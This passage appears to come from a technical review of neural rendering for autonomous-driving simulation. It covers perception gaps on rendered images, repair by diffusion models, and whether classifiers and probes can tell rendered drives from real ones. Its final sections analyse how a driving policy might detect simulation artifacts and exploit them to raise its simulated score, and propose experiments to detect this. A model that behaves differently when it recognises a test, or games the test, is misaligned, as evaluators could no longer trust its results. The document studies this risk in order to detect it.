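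One objection to tuning a detector on renderings is that it adapts the system to the test. If the developer uses the tuned detector only in simulation, the software that passes the test is not the software in the car. The developer can avoid this by putting the tuned detector in the car too, but then the car has to drive at least as well on real roads as it did with the original.

Lindström and colleagues reply that performance on real images suffers little or not at all, and sometimes improves. Their results support this for BEVFormer and MapTRv2 when the models were trained on actual renderings. FCOS3D lost one point with renderings and gained slightly with imitations. PETR is a clear exception, because its mAP on real images fell from 38.6 to 35.1 with renderings and to 31.4 with imitations.

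The renderings may not have caused PETR's decline, since it also lost 4.6 points with ordinary distortions. The researchers trained those three versions of PETR with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but used 10⁻⁸ for the version trained only on real images. At a rate 2,000 times lower, that version's weights would hardly have changed. A fairer control would have continued training on real images at the higher rate.

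The size of PETR's gap also depends on the baseline. The researchers measured every gap against the original model's accuracy on real images, which gives 32% for PETR tuned with imitation renderings. Comparing the tuned model's scores on real and rendered images (31.4 and 26.1) would give only 17%, partly because the tuned model is worse on real images than the original.

Agreement between a model's outputs on real and rendered frames may rise after tuning because the model has learned to ignore artifacts, or because it has learned to recognise renderings and process them differently. The second solution could fail as soon as the developer changes the renderer. The training labels also stay the same where the renderer has smeared a pedestrian beyond recognition, so training may reward the model for guessing an object from the smear. Lindström (2026) concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Neural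 Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, that developers have to check the effect of such training for each combination of renderer and model.

In other studies, researchers trained models on rendered scenes and tested them on real images. *Gaussian Splatting is an Effective Data Generator for 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that adding splatted scenes to the nuScenes training data raised a single-camera detector's mAP from 31.2 to 33.2. In *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025) describe how developers at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, inserted rare obstacles into rebuilt scenes. With this extra training data, the company's perception model found 69% of the hanging chains in real recordings, up from 37%, though its overall precision for obstacles fell from 87.8% to 86.5%. These results show that what a model learns from renderings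 can help it on real roads. They are weaker evidence that training for robustness is harmless, because the scenes also contained additional objects, which may account for the gains.

### Moving and turning the cameras

Lindström and colleagues tested views from beside the recorded path by moving the simulated car 1 and 2 m sideways in 14 scenes. They chose scenes where this didn't put the cameras inside a wall or another vehicle. After correcting the detected boxes for the shift, they compared the detections with those on the real, unshifted images. They used only the models trained on imitation renderings, which were the most robust overall in the earlier tests.

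| Sideways shift | FID | FCOS3D agreement | PETR agreement | BEVFormer agreement | MapTRv2 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 | 59.2 |
| 1 m | 77.0 | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 m | 95.7 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 39.6 |

The decline comes partly from worse renderings and partly from the changed view. A real camera 2 m to the left might also lose sight of a car behind a van. Some positions are also unfamiliar to the model. In one example, the 2 m shift put the car across the edge of the road, but MapTRv2 drew the edge beside the car, as if the car were still in its lane. Cars rarely straddle a road edge in the training data, so the model might make the same mistake with a real image.

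The experiment with rotated cameras suggests that unfamiliarity matters a great deal. On the split with separate places, a MapTRv2 model trained with ordinary renderings scored 24.6 mAP facing forward, 11.4 with the cameras turned by 30 degrees, and 5.2 at 90 degrees. The renderings did not look noticeably worse. The score recovered to 12.1 at 180 degrees, probably because the lane markings run parallel to the car again, although the FID there was worse than at 30 degrees.

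Adding rotated renderings to the training data raised the score at 90 degrees from 5.2 to 17.3. The test images were the same, so they already contained much of the information, and the earlier model had failed to use it. But the new training also exposed the model to the artifacts at those angles, so some of the gain may have come from adapting to them. On real images, the added rotations raised mAP from 26.6 to 27.5.

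A tester can isolate the effect of rendering by using images from CARLA as the true images, as Li and colleagues did. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* used two sets of cameras on the same simulated vehicle, one 50 cm lower than the other, and fitted NeuRAD to the higher set. NeuRAD's LPIPS was 0.170 on held-out frames from the higher cameras and a worse 0.235 on frames from the lower ones. With this set-up, a tester can run a detector on the true and rendered images from the same viewpoint. However, the true images also come from a game engine, so the comparison doesn't measure the difference between a game engine and a real camera.

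### Image scores as a substitute for the test

An easily computed image score that predicted the gap would save the effort of running every perception model on every reconstruction. Lindström and colleagues averaged four scores over each scene and compared them with BEVFormer's detection agreement. All four correlated with agreement, but LPIPS and FID had stronger correlations and fewer outliers than PSNR and SSIM, a measure of local structural similarity.

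The thesis gives an example of how PSNR can mislead. The detector missed a blurred pedestrian in a NeuRAD rendering with a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, but found the same pedestrian after Lindström shifted the colours of the original photograph, even though that image's PSNR was only 24.6 decibels. PSNR weights an error in the sky the same as an equally large one on a person. *DIRT* (2026), which proposes a different rendering method, argues that PSNR also tends to reward blur and therefore favours Gaussian splatting, whose basic elements have soft edges. That argument helps the paper's own method, which does better on LPIPS than on PSNR.

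FID needs no matching real image, so Lindström suggests finding how it relates to agreement on interpolated views, then using that relationship to decide how far a simulated car may leave the recorded path. FID also correlated with agreement in the shifted scenes, though agreement there includes the effect of the new viewpoint.

The correlations come from different scenes with one renderer and one detector, so they don't establish that a renderer with better LPIPS will have a smaller gap than another renderer. *SaLF* (2025) stores a scene as small cubes instead of Gaussians. On a public dataset, the better version of SaLF had an LPIPS of 0.344, worse than UniSim's 0.288. But on 187 highway recordings, detections on SaLF's renderings matched those on real data better than UniSim's did, with an average precision of 0.78 against 0.74. The change of roads could explain the reversal, but the result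 is still a reason not to choose a simulator by LPIPS alone. Liao and colleagues also note that LPIPS may miss distortions that its pretrained network has not learned to represent.

### Results from later simulators

Later work supports the finding that the gap depends on the model. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) compared two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, on 14 nuScenes sequences. UniAD detected objects practically as well in rendered images as in real ones, while VAD's nuScenes detection score (NDS) differed by about three points. Each model planned about equally accurate paths from real and rendered images. A renderer that produces almost no gap for one model may therefore still produce one for another.

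Scores averaged over frames also don't show whether errors cluster. A tracking system can bridge a single missed detection, but a van smeared in the reconstruction may be smeared in every frame. To see the consequences, a tester has to check how such errors affect the planner's output. On the 187 highway recordings, the end points of five-second plans based on real and rendered data differed by an average of 0.83 for SaLF and 0.99 for UniSim, presumably in metres.

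Zeng and colleagues let such errors accumulate over a drive, using Gaussian splatting to render both camera and lidar data. They reran 50 clips, in which the car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in, and measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real drive. In the baseline runs, the planner received the perception results from the real drive, adjusted for the simulated car's position. In the other runs, the perception software processed rendered sensor data.

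The developers consider the differences small relative to the length of the drives, which averaged 110 m for following and 180 m for cut-ins. But in the cut-in clips, the 90th percentile of sideways drift rose from 0.04 m to 0.99 m. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so a 0.99 m drift would take it over the line. The median lengthwise drift in those clips fell from 3.19 m to 0.90 m, which suggests that the baseline also had errors.

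The exact gap sizes from 2024 apply only to NeuRAD and the four models tested with it. Finding out whether FCOS3D's 58% drop also occurs with a current splatting system would require repeating the test. Lindström wrote in May 2026 that large studies across models, scenes and rendering qualities "remain scarce".

### Lidar

A lidar renderer has to reproduce missing measurements as well as distances. Some beams never return to the scanner, for instance because a shiny surface deflects them. If the simulator produces a point for every beam, the detector receives a denser outline of a car than a real scanner would give it. The detector might then find the car more easily in simulation than on the road, so the test would overstate its performance.

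*SaLF* compares how closely three simulators match a real scanner. NeuRAD had a median distance error of 8.5 cm and correctly predicted whether a beam would return 96.2% of the time. The figures were 10.0 cm and 91.0% for UniSim, and 11.1 cm and 92.7% for the larger version of SaLF. Even at NeuRAD's rate, a sweep of 100,000 beams would have 3,800 points wrongly present or absent. These figures don't measure how a detector responds, which depends on where the errors fall, since a few hundred false points on a car matter more than thousands spread over the road.

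Many driving systems combine cameras and lidar, and in simulation the two may conflict. Turki, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *SimULi* that existing simulators deal with inconsistencies between the sensors by favouring one at the expense of the other. Their system, from NVIDIA, keeps separate Gaussians for camera and lidar and adds a penalty when the two sets diverge. Testing a camera detector alone would not reveal such a conflict, because the detector receives no lidar data.

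### The scenes left out

Lindström and colleagues excluded 39 of the 150 validation scenes because no neural renderer for driving data could then handle lens flare or water spray. The gaps they measured therefore apply to daytime driving in mostly dry weather. According to the thesis, poles and other thin objects can also become semi-transparent in long night-time exposures, and glare can leave patches of false matter floating in the scene.

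In such scenes, the system could perform worse or better in simulation than on the road. A half-transparent rendered pole is harder to detect than a real one. But if the renderer leaves out the spray that covered the real lens, the simulated image is clearer than the camera's, and the system may detect a car in the rain that it would have missed on the road.

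## Repairing views away from the recorded path

Developers repair the views beside the recorded path by giving the fitting program information that the recorded images lack. Some of it is measured, such as the road height in the lidar data. Where the sensors measured nothing, a generative model trained on other images can supply a plausible guess, but developers can't check it against the recording.

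### Keeping the road on its surface

A front camera sees the road at a shallow angle, so a small error in height causes a large error in depth. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the fitting program puts part of a lane marking 10 cm below the surface, on the same camera ray as the true point. The recorded view still looks right, but a point that is really 10 m away is now at about 10.7 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 19 pixels out of place after the car moves 3 m sideways.

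NVIDIA's NuRec builds a mesh of the ground from lidar points and starts a Gaussian at each corner of the mesh. The fitting program penalises the height and tilt of road Gaussians, and also penalises those that are too thick. These penalties don't apply to Gaussians from other layers, so the program uses image labels to stop those Gaussians from contributing to the road's appearance. Li Auto adds a constraint on the direction the surface faces.

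Real roads slope and bend, so a single plane would be wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ReconDreamer#*, instead fitted a small plane to the lidar points around each ground Gaussian. If p is the centre of those points and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, this step moves the Gaussian's centre μ onto the plane:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-n\,n^{T}(\mu-p)$$

The product nᵀ(μ − p) is the Gaussian's height above the plane. The step removes only that height, so the Gaussian can still move along the road to match the images. The previous version, ReconDreamer++, kept the position and number of the ground Gaussians fixed. In the new version they can also split and multiply. In one test area their number rose from about 459,000 to 782,000, and the road had fewer holes.

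Road constraints correct depth errors on the ground but not elsewhere, such as on a parked van or a shop front. The local planes can also be wrong at kerbs or where a verge is mislabelled as road.

### Shifted views made from measurements

Li Auto also makes training images for positions that the car never occupied. It projects the lidar points and camera frames into a virtual camera off to the side, and uses the result as an extra image for the fitting program to match. This mainly addresses Gaussians whose colour fits the recorded views but is wrong from the side. It also exposes points at the wrong depth.

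The virtual image can contain only surfaces that the sensors recorded, in the colours they had from the original position. Reflections would therefore not move with the viewpoint, and the fitted scene would reproduce that error. As evidence, Li Auto has published images from 3 m to the left, but no scores. Vehicles and pedestrians often remain incomplete even with the virtual images, because other objects hid parts of them and few lidar points reached them. Li Auto therefore uses a diffusion model to repair them during training.

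### One repair loop, step by step

A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise from them, and in the process it learns what photographs usually look like. With further training, it can turn a faulty rendering into a plausible clean image. That training needs pairs, each with a faulty rendering and a real image of the same view. Real images are usually available only on the recorded path, but the worst faults occur away from it. Liu and colleagues solved this with a round trip:

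1. The fitting program builds a Gaussian scene from the log but stops early. Its renderings of the recorded path are blurred and ghosted, and each has a matching real frame.
2. A generative video model called DriveRestorer learns from these pairs to turn faulty frames into real ones.
3. The program fits the main scene. As it does so, it renders paths shifted to the side, has DriveRestorer clean the frames, and uses them as training images alongside the real ones.
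4. The program renders shifted paths from the finished scene and fits an auxiliary scene to those renderings, this time without stopping early and without DriveRestorer.
5. It renders the auxiliary scene from the recorded path. For this scene, the recorded path is the one off to the side, so the frames have the faults that a sideways shift causes. Real images exist for all of them.
6. DriveRestorer trains on the old and new pairs together. The program refits the main scene with the improved DriveRestorer, then returns to step 4 with more shifted paths.

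ReconDreamer and ReconDreamer++, both from 2025, trained their restorer on scenes whose fitting was stopped early, rather than using a round trip. Those scenes are blurred differently from a scene viewed from the next lane.

The round trip can correct only faults that are visible from the recorded path. Suppose the recorded frames show only the back of a parked van. If the van has the wrong side panel in the main scene, the auxiliary scene copies the error, and there is no real image of the side to check it against. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't verify unseen geometry and that the restorer may produce a "coherent but incorrect appearance".

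### Results at 3 and 6 metres

Without real images at the shifted positions, Liu and colleagues used perception models to check whether things were in the right place. The vehicle score compares the boxes that a detector finds in the rendering with the annotated boxes projected into the same view. It divides the area that the boxes share by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. The lane score does the same for lane markings, on a scale up to 100. These are the results on the Waymo dataset:

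| Method | Vehicles, 3 m | Lanes, 3 m | FID, 3 m | Vehicles, 6 m | Lanes, 6 m | FID, 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians (no repair) | 0.498 | 53.2 | 130.8 | 0.374 | 49.3 | 213.0 |
| ReconDreamer | 0.539 | 54.6 | 93.6 | 0.467 | 52.6 | 149.2 |
| ReconDreamer++ | 0.572 | 57.1 | 72.0 | 0.489 | 56.6 | 111.9 |
| ReconDreamer# | 0.598 | 58.8 | 66.4 | 0.532 | 58.3 | 95.0 |

ReconDreamer# had a better vehicle score 6 m from the recorded path, nearly two lanes over, than Street Gaussians had at 3 m. The repair did not harm image quality on the recorded path, where ReconDreamer# had a PSNR of 36.9 decibels, against 36.5 for Street Gaussians.

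On nuScenes, ReconDreamer#'s renderings at 6 m were, as a set, much more like real images than ReconDreamer++'s, with FID falling by 29%, from 187.5 to 134.0. But detectors were hardly better at finding vehicles and lanes where they should be. The vehicle score rose only from 0.268 to 0.277, and the lane score from 49.3 to 49.5.

When Liu and colleagues added the round trip to ReconDreamer++ without the new ground model, FID on Waymo at 6 m improved from 111.9 to 100.1, but the lane score fell from 56.6 to 56.0. Adding the ground model as well raised the lane score to 58.3. The generative model improved the appearance of the road, but the ground model's lidar planes were needed to keep the markings in place.

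Liu and colleagues also compared rendered views with real images from a neighbouring lane, using the benchmark by Han and colleagues. PSNR was 15.1 decibels for Street Gaussians, 20.5 for ReconDreamer++ and 21.6 for ReconDreamer#. These scores are stronger evidence than a lower FID, because an invented shop front would have to match the real one to score well. Even with ReconDreamer#, a typical pixel was off by about 21 on the 0 to 255 scale. The researchers masked out moving objects, so the test doesn't cover the vehicles that a planner has to avoid.

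### Checking the generator's details against the recording

Song, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ConFixGS*, try to separate recovered detail from invented detail before it enters the scene. They start from a fast reconstruction that a network produces in a single pass, render new views from it and clean them with a diffusion model. They then use the reconstruction's depth to find where each cleaned pixel would appear in the real images. If e is the average colour difference between the pixel and the real images, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel gets the weight

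$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=0.1$$

A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.61, while a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01 and almost removes the pixel from the fitting. The program then averages the weights over small patches of the image. The weights also limit where the program may add new Gaussians.

Without this check, PSNR on nuScenes fell from 19.0 to 17.5 decibels, and LPIPS and a measure of consistency over time also got worse. Walls that looked like cabinets and windows patterned like billboards appeared in the scenes. But FID improved slightly, from 166.9 to 161.6. FID correlated with BEVFormer's agreement in the tests by Lindström and colleagues, but here it did not penalise objects that did not exist.

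PSNR and FID also gave opposite rankings for ConFixGS and Difix3D, an earlier diffusion repair method. When both started from the same kind of fast reconstruction on Waymo, ConFixGS had the higher PSNR, 24.1 decibels against 20.3, but Difix3D had the better FID, 85.9 against 92.3.

ConFixGS and ReconDreamer# can't be ranked from these figures. Song and colleagues gave their system every fifth frame of a drive and tested it on the four frames in between, which are interpolated views. They show large sideways shifts only in pictures. Their check is weakest for surfaces that no camera saw. Where the first reconstruction has geometry that no real image covers, the pixel gets a fixed weight of 0.3, so the diffusion model can still influence the scene. Conversely, the check may reject a correct reflection because its colour changes with the viewing angle.

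### Harmonizer and the cost of a better picture

ReconDreamer# and ConFixGS use generated images to improve the 3D scene, so later frames come from the same model. NVIDIA's Harmonizer can instead work at run time, redrawing each rendered frame before the driving system receives it.

*DiffusionHarmonizer* (Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues, 2026) is built from an image diffusion model. The original model starts from random noise and needs many steps. DiffusionHarmonizer starts from the rendered frame and makes one pass without added noise, so the same input always gives the same output. To limit flicker, it also takes up to four of its own previous output frames as input.

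Some of Harmonizer's training pairs contain deliberately poor reconstructions. In others, the developers changed a car's colours or lighting so that it no longer matched the street, or removed its shadow. Harmonizer therefore addresses some faults that correcting the geometry can't fix, such as an inserted car that appears to float because it casts no shadow.

In a video comparison, people chose Harmonizer's output over the second-best method's 84% of the time. The test material included drives shifted 2 m sideways. The vote measures how realistic the videos look to people, which may not match how realistic they are as input to a driving system.

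NVIDIA warns in its guide that Harmonizer usually worsens image-quality measures and the results of downstream tasks, despite an obvious visual benefit. It gives no figures for either effect. NVIDIA suggests that one possible cause is that the cameras used to train Harmonizer differ from those on the target vehicle in lens distortion and image processing. It recommends further training on at least 3,000 pairs of rendered and real frames from the target cameras, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and says this can resolve the loss of quality.

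Camera differences may not be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues tried a final diffusion pass over their renderings, with two starting models on three datasets. FID improved in all six cases, but PSNR fell in five. On Waymo, one version's PSNR fell from 27.9 to 25.4 decibels. A rendering near a recorded position is often already close to the real image, so a model that redraws it has little to correct and can easily introduce errors.

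NVIDIA's remedy also depends on real images, so the image pairs used for adaptation come from ordinary reconstructions of recorded views. Good scores after adaptation would show that Harmonizer no longer damages those views, but not that it draws the scene correctly from one lane over.

### Vehicles with their unseen sides filled in

NVIDIA's *Asset Harvester* (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) replaces a partly recorded object, such as a van seen only from behind, with a complete generated one. The program cuts pictures of the van out of the log and discards any in which another object's bounding box comes between the van and the camera. It then keeps a few sharp ones taken from angles as different as possible. A diffusion model uses these to generate 16 views around the van, and a second network converts the views into Gaussians in a single pass.

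The developers avoided starting from the partial Gaussian reconstruction because it tends to overfit the visible side and carry its artifacts into the completed vehicle. They trained the diffusion model on renderings of artificial 3D models and on 278,000 sets of pictures of real road users and machinery. The model can therefore generate a plausible side for a van, but it can't determine whether the real van's sliding door was open unless one of the pictures of that van showed it.

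The new vehicle usually doesn't match the colours of the scene and has no shadow, so NVIDIA recommends correcting it with Harmonizer, a second generative model. A complete vehicle is better for a test than one that vanishes when seen from the side, but the test then shows how the system responds to a plausible van, which may differ from the one on the recorded street. A later section covers an experiment on how completed vehicles affect a planner.

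### Does a better picture hide the boundary?

If repaired images look real, they might seem to remove the simulation boundary. The clearest evidence against this comes from Para-Lane, where real images exist one and two lanes over. Zanjani, Cai and Habibian (2026), in *Enhancing Novel View Synthesis via Geometry Grounded Set Diffusion*, used it to compare Difix3D with their own method, SetDiff. These are the results one lane over:

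| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splatting alone | 17.05 | 0.524 | 0.446 |
| Splatting with Difix3D | 17.62 | 0.470 | 0.234 |
| Splatting with SetDiff | 20.20 | 0.586 | 0.208 |

Difix3D almost halved LPIPS but lowered SSIM, so the repaired image looked better but its local structure matched the real image less closely. SetDiff improved all three measures. It gives the diffusion model several recorded images and, for every pixel, the estimated 3D position of the surface, so the model can copy a detail from a recorded image of the same spot instead of inventing it. Where the recorded images show too little of the new view, SetDiff too may produce plausible content that is misplaced or wrong.

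It is well established that repair can replace a visible fault with invented detail, but it is much less clear how often this changes a planner's decision. An invented lane marking could matter to a driving system, while a billboard-like pattern on a wall may not. NVIDIA's report of worse downstream results suggests that some of the changes do matter to perception, but it gives no figures or breakdown by cause, so we can't tell how many.

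Repaired images still differ more from the recording as the car moves away from the recorded path, but the increase is smaller than without repair. On PandaSet, another driving dataset, ReconDreamer#'s FID was 12.8 on the recorded path, 52.7 at 2 m and 63.8 at 3 m. Without repair, Street Gaussians went from 14.6 to 66.3 and 80.7. Part of the increase comes from the new viewpoint, since real images from the next lane would also differ from the recorded ones.

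Diffusion models may leave a statistical signature in the driving images they repair, but these experiments don't establish that they do. The experiments used image scores, perception models and human viewers, but no classifier trained to separate repaired frames from real ones. There are reasons to expect a signature. Zhang and colleagues found that simple one-step training produced fine checkerboard patterns, and they added a training penalty to suppress them. Harmonizer also passes every frame through the same image decoder, which could leave similar traces in all of them.

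A policy could infer which lane the human drove in from a signature that grew stronger with distance from the recorded path, whereas a signature of equal strength in every frame would only identify the simulation. A distance-dependent signature is plausible for methods like ReconDreamer#, because real images determine most of the scene near the path and generated ones contribute more further out. The repair might then replace the blur that revealed the human's lane with a subtler cue containing the same information.

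A researcher could use Para-Lane's three parallel drives to test whether repaired views reveal which lane they were built from. The researcher would fit and repair one scene from the left lane and another from the right, render the middle lane from both, and train a network to identify the source lane. Because the viewpoint is the same, a network that succeeded on unfamiliar streets would have to be using traces of the reconstruction or differences in light between the drives. Real images from the outer lanes would help measure how well the light alone identifies the lane.

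## Can a network tell a rendered drive from a real one?

A network probably can tell a rendered drive from a real one, but nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train a classifier on real camera frames and on NeRF or Gaussian renderings of the same streets, then measure its accuracy on new streets and on an unfamiliar renderer. The closest forensic work deals with altered scenes. *GS-Checker* (2025) locates tampering in Gaussian scenes, and *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting deliberately corrupted ones. A detector could do well at either task and still fail to tell an unaltered rendering from a photograph.

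There also seems to be no published study that probes a driving policy for the difference between rendered and real drives. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. If it beats chance on new data, the activations contain information about that difference. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviews 235 studies and finds that only 61 combine metrics from different families, such as sensor data and driving behaviour. It notes that even combining them doesn't establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

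The available evidence comes from robot arms, a drone, and driving models whose developers tried to make real and simulated images look alike to the network.

### Probes inside robot-arm policies

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a marked position, using images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera. Each policy learned from a mixture of real demonstrations, which a person gave by remote control, and simulated ones from an automatic planner. The simulator was conventional, and its lighting, colours and camera position differed from the laboratory's. The researchers then probed each policy's embedding of its observations and its last activation before the output.

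| Real demonstrations | Simulated demonstrations | Chance of drawing a real example in training | Probe accuracy, observation embedding | Probe accuracy, final activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 2,000 | 75% | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 500 | 75% | 100% | 84% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 93% |

Perfect accuracy on the embedding is unsurprising because the lighting differs so plainly. The results for the final activation are more interesting because later layers could have discarded information about the source of an image, yet some of it survived to the point where the network computes the action. However, the person and the planner pushed the block in different ways, so the probe may partly have detected the intended motion rather than the source of the image.

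Wei and colleagues also tested whether recognising the simulation helped the policy. They used a second simulator in place of the real world so that they could remove the visual and physical differences separately. When the physics differed, making the two simulators look identical lowered the success rate, and giving the policy an explicit label for the environment restored it. When the physics matched, making them look identical raised the success rate. Recognising the simulation therefore helped when the right action depended on which simulator the policy was in. A driving policy trained on both real and resimulated drives could likewise benefit from telling them apart if the two call for different actions.

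Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*. The policies' features for the two environments largely overlapped in two-dimensional plots, but a two-layer network separated them with about 100% accuracy on validation data in every setting. One setting changed only the mass, friction and size of the objects and kept their appearance similar. The features also included the robot's readings of its own position, so the classifier had information beyond the images.

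On two of the three tasks, the policies did worse in that physics-only setting than when the environments also differed in appearance. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policies being less able to distinguish the environments. If so, a probe with access to the labels extracted a distinction that the policies hardly used.

### Networks trained to blur the difference

Some developers train a network so that its features for real and simulated images are hard to tell apart. A discriminator learns to classify the features as real or simulated, and the training program reverses the discriminator's gradient before passing it back to the image encoder. The encoder therefore learns features that the discriminator classifies poorly.

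Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, used this method for a drone that learned to fly in Gaussian scenes. The drone completed eight of ten real flights and nine of ten simulated ones. The paper describes the encoder's features for real and rendered images as virtually indistinguishable, but it reports an index of separability rather than a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart. A lower index is supposed to mean better mixing, yet the paper takes the original encoder's low value of 0.06 as a sign of poor mixing.

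Its classification figures are for a different task, identifying which of five altered versions of the environment an image came from. Logistic regression was right 91% of the time with the original encoder's features, 54% after adversarial training, and 40% when the researchers also varied the colours and field of view during training. Guessing among five equally common versions would give 20%, so a simple classifier could still detect some of the difference in style.

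The drone study also shows how hard it is to know what a discriminator has learned. An action camera recorded the videos used to build the Gaussian scenes, but the drone carried a cheaper industrial camera. The discriminator could have told rendered images from real ones by lens distortion or exposure, without using any rendering artifact.

The closest example in driving is Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*. Their renderer draws vehicles as coloured boxes and lanes as lines on a black background. They trained a planner with a discriminator of this kind and a second penalty that pulled the features of each real image toward those of its drawn counterpart. The paper reports how well the planner drove, but not how often the discriminator was right.

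Feng and colleagues replaced half of a planner's real training images with drawings, and it predicted paths on real images better than after training on real images alone. Replacing the drawings' black background with a more natural sky and ground raised the path error from 0.91 to 1.33. Images can therefore be obviously artificial and still teach a planner something that works on real ones. An earlier system, described in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), computed its driving commands from features shared by real and simulated images, and drove 3 km between interventions on a real lane-following task.

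### What a high score may be measuring

A classifier that tells real Boston frames from Singapore renderings with 99% accuracy may have learned which side of the road people drive on. Pairing each real frame with a rendering of the same moment removes this cue, because every street then appears equally often in both sets.

The training and test frames should still come from different places, or the classifier could memorise that a particular tree is blurred whenever it is rendered. With nuScenes, that requires avoiding the standard split, as Lindström and colleagues did in their second test of the mapping model.

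File handling can also reveal which frames are real. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave a faint grid. If a researcher stores real frames as JPEGs and renderings without compression, a network can identify the real ones by the grid. Resizing, and the sharpening and noise reduction inside a camera, can have a similar effect.

Whether such a difference is a confound depends on what the driving system receives. If the grid appeared only because of how the researcher saved the data, it is a confound and unrelated to the simulator. But if the car's cameras compress their images and the simulator's do not, the missing grid is a real difference between the simulation and the road, and a policy could use it. Missing sensor noise is also a trace of the simulation. Fitting a scene to many frames averages out much of the noise, so a rendering may be cleaner than any photograph.

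High accuracy on the training frames is weak evidence that a network can tell rendered images from real ones. The drone's encoder produces 4,480 numbers per image, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,481 images. A researcher should report accuracy on new places and repeat the experiment with shuffled training labels, which should reduce that accuracy to chance.

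The number of places matters more than the number of frames. If the network classified either all or none of the frames from each place correctly, its measured accuracy on 40 places would have a standard error of up to √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% would then be compatible with guessing.

Testing a classifier on a renderer it wasn't trained on shows whether the traces it learned are common to different renderers. A classifier that learned NeuRAD's artifacts might fail on Gaussian splatting, for example. But that failure wouldn't make exploitation less likely for a policy that always trains in the same simulator, because the policy needs to learn only that simulator's traces.

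### A test that separates the three questions

One experiment could measure separately whether a policy behaves the same on both kinds of input, whether its features distinguish them, and whether artifacts change its plan:

1. Fit the scenes without the test frames. Render those frames from the recorded positions and pair them with the real ones, using the same resizing and compression for both. If the policy uses several past frames, make matched clips.
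2. Run the unchanged policy on both versions, with the same route and speed, and record the T points of each planned path. If pₜ is a point planned from the real input and qₜ the corresponding point from the rendered input, the difference is

$$D=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert$$

3. Freeze the policy and train a linear probe on its activations h. The probe estimates the probability that the input was rendered as 1/(1 + exp(−(u · h + b))), where training chooses the weights u and the constant b. Test it on separate places and on a second renderer.
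4. Add renderer artifacts to the real frames and measure how far the plan moves. As a control, add ordinary blur or noise that changes the pixels by the same average amount.

The tester can get a baseline for the plan difference D by adding a little fresh noise to each real frame and measuring how far the plan moves.

Step 4 is necessary because a rendering may change the content of the scene as well as its appearance. If a pedestrian has vanished from the rendering, a change in the policy's plan doesn't show that the policy is responding to the artifacts themselves. The translation network that Lindström and colleagues built to imitate NeRF renderings could add the artifacts, since it works on single photographs. It might also smear a pedestrian, so the tester should restore the original pixels around road users and lane markings, and do the same in the control images.

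These are the most informative outcomes:

| Plans on real and rendered frames | Probe on new places | Plan after adding artifacts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Near chance | Unchanged | The test found no difference on the recorded path, though a stronger probe might |
| Match | Accurate | Unchanged | The features contain the difference, but it has little effect on the plan |
| Differ | Accurate | Changed | Artifacts alone can move the plan |
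| Differ | Accurate | Unchanged | Something else moves the plan, such as a missing object or an artifact that step 4 did not reproduce |
| Differ | Near chance | Unchanged | The renderer makes errors without a common signature, such as replacing one pedestrian with pavement |

A changed plan is evidence of exploitation only if the change would raise the score in simulation, for example by moving the plan closer to the recorded path.

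The round trip that Liu and colleagues used to train their repair model suggests a way to check this. A tester could build one auxiliary scene from views shifted to the left and another from views shifted to the right, then render both from the recorded path. The two renders would show the same street from the same viewpoint, but with different faults. If a policy consistently steered left in the first scene and right in the second across many streets, it would be using the faults to find the path from which each scene was built. A policy trained only on real drives would serve as a control. A closed-loop test would be needed to measure whether the steering also raised the score.

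### Why equal outputs can leave the information in place

A developer who finds a gap could train the policy to produce the same plan from both versions of each frame. This would not necessarily make the two versions indistinguishable inside the network. Suppose the last layer receives two features, the car's distance y from the lane centre and a number r that is 0 for real frames and d for rendered ones. It computes the steering as

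$$s=-0.5\,y+w\,r$$

The outputs for a matched pair then differ by wd, and the developer penalises the square of this difference, w²d². Training can reduce the penalty to zero by shrinking either w, the weight on the telltale feature, or d, the size of the feature. The gradient is 2wd² for w and 2w²d for d. If w starts at 0.2 and d at 1, the gradients are 0.4 and 0.08, so w shrinks five times as fast at first.

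With small training steps on this penalty alone, d² − w² stays at 0.96. By the time w reaches zero, d has fallen only from 1 to about 0.98. The policy now steers identically on both inputs, but a probe that reads r can still identify every rendered frame. The penalty's gradient is also zero at this point, so more training on it won't remove r. If the developer later trained the policy in simulation and r helped to predict the score, w could grow again.

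The numbers would differ in a real network, and other parts of the training might remove r, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning on rendered images.

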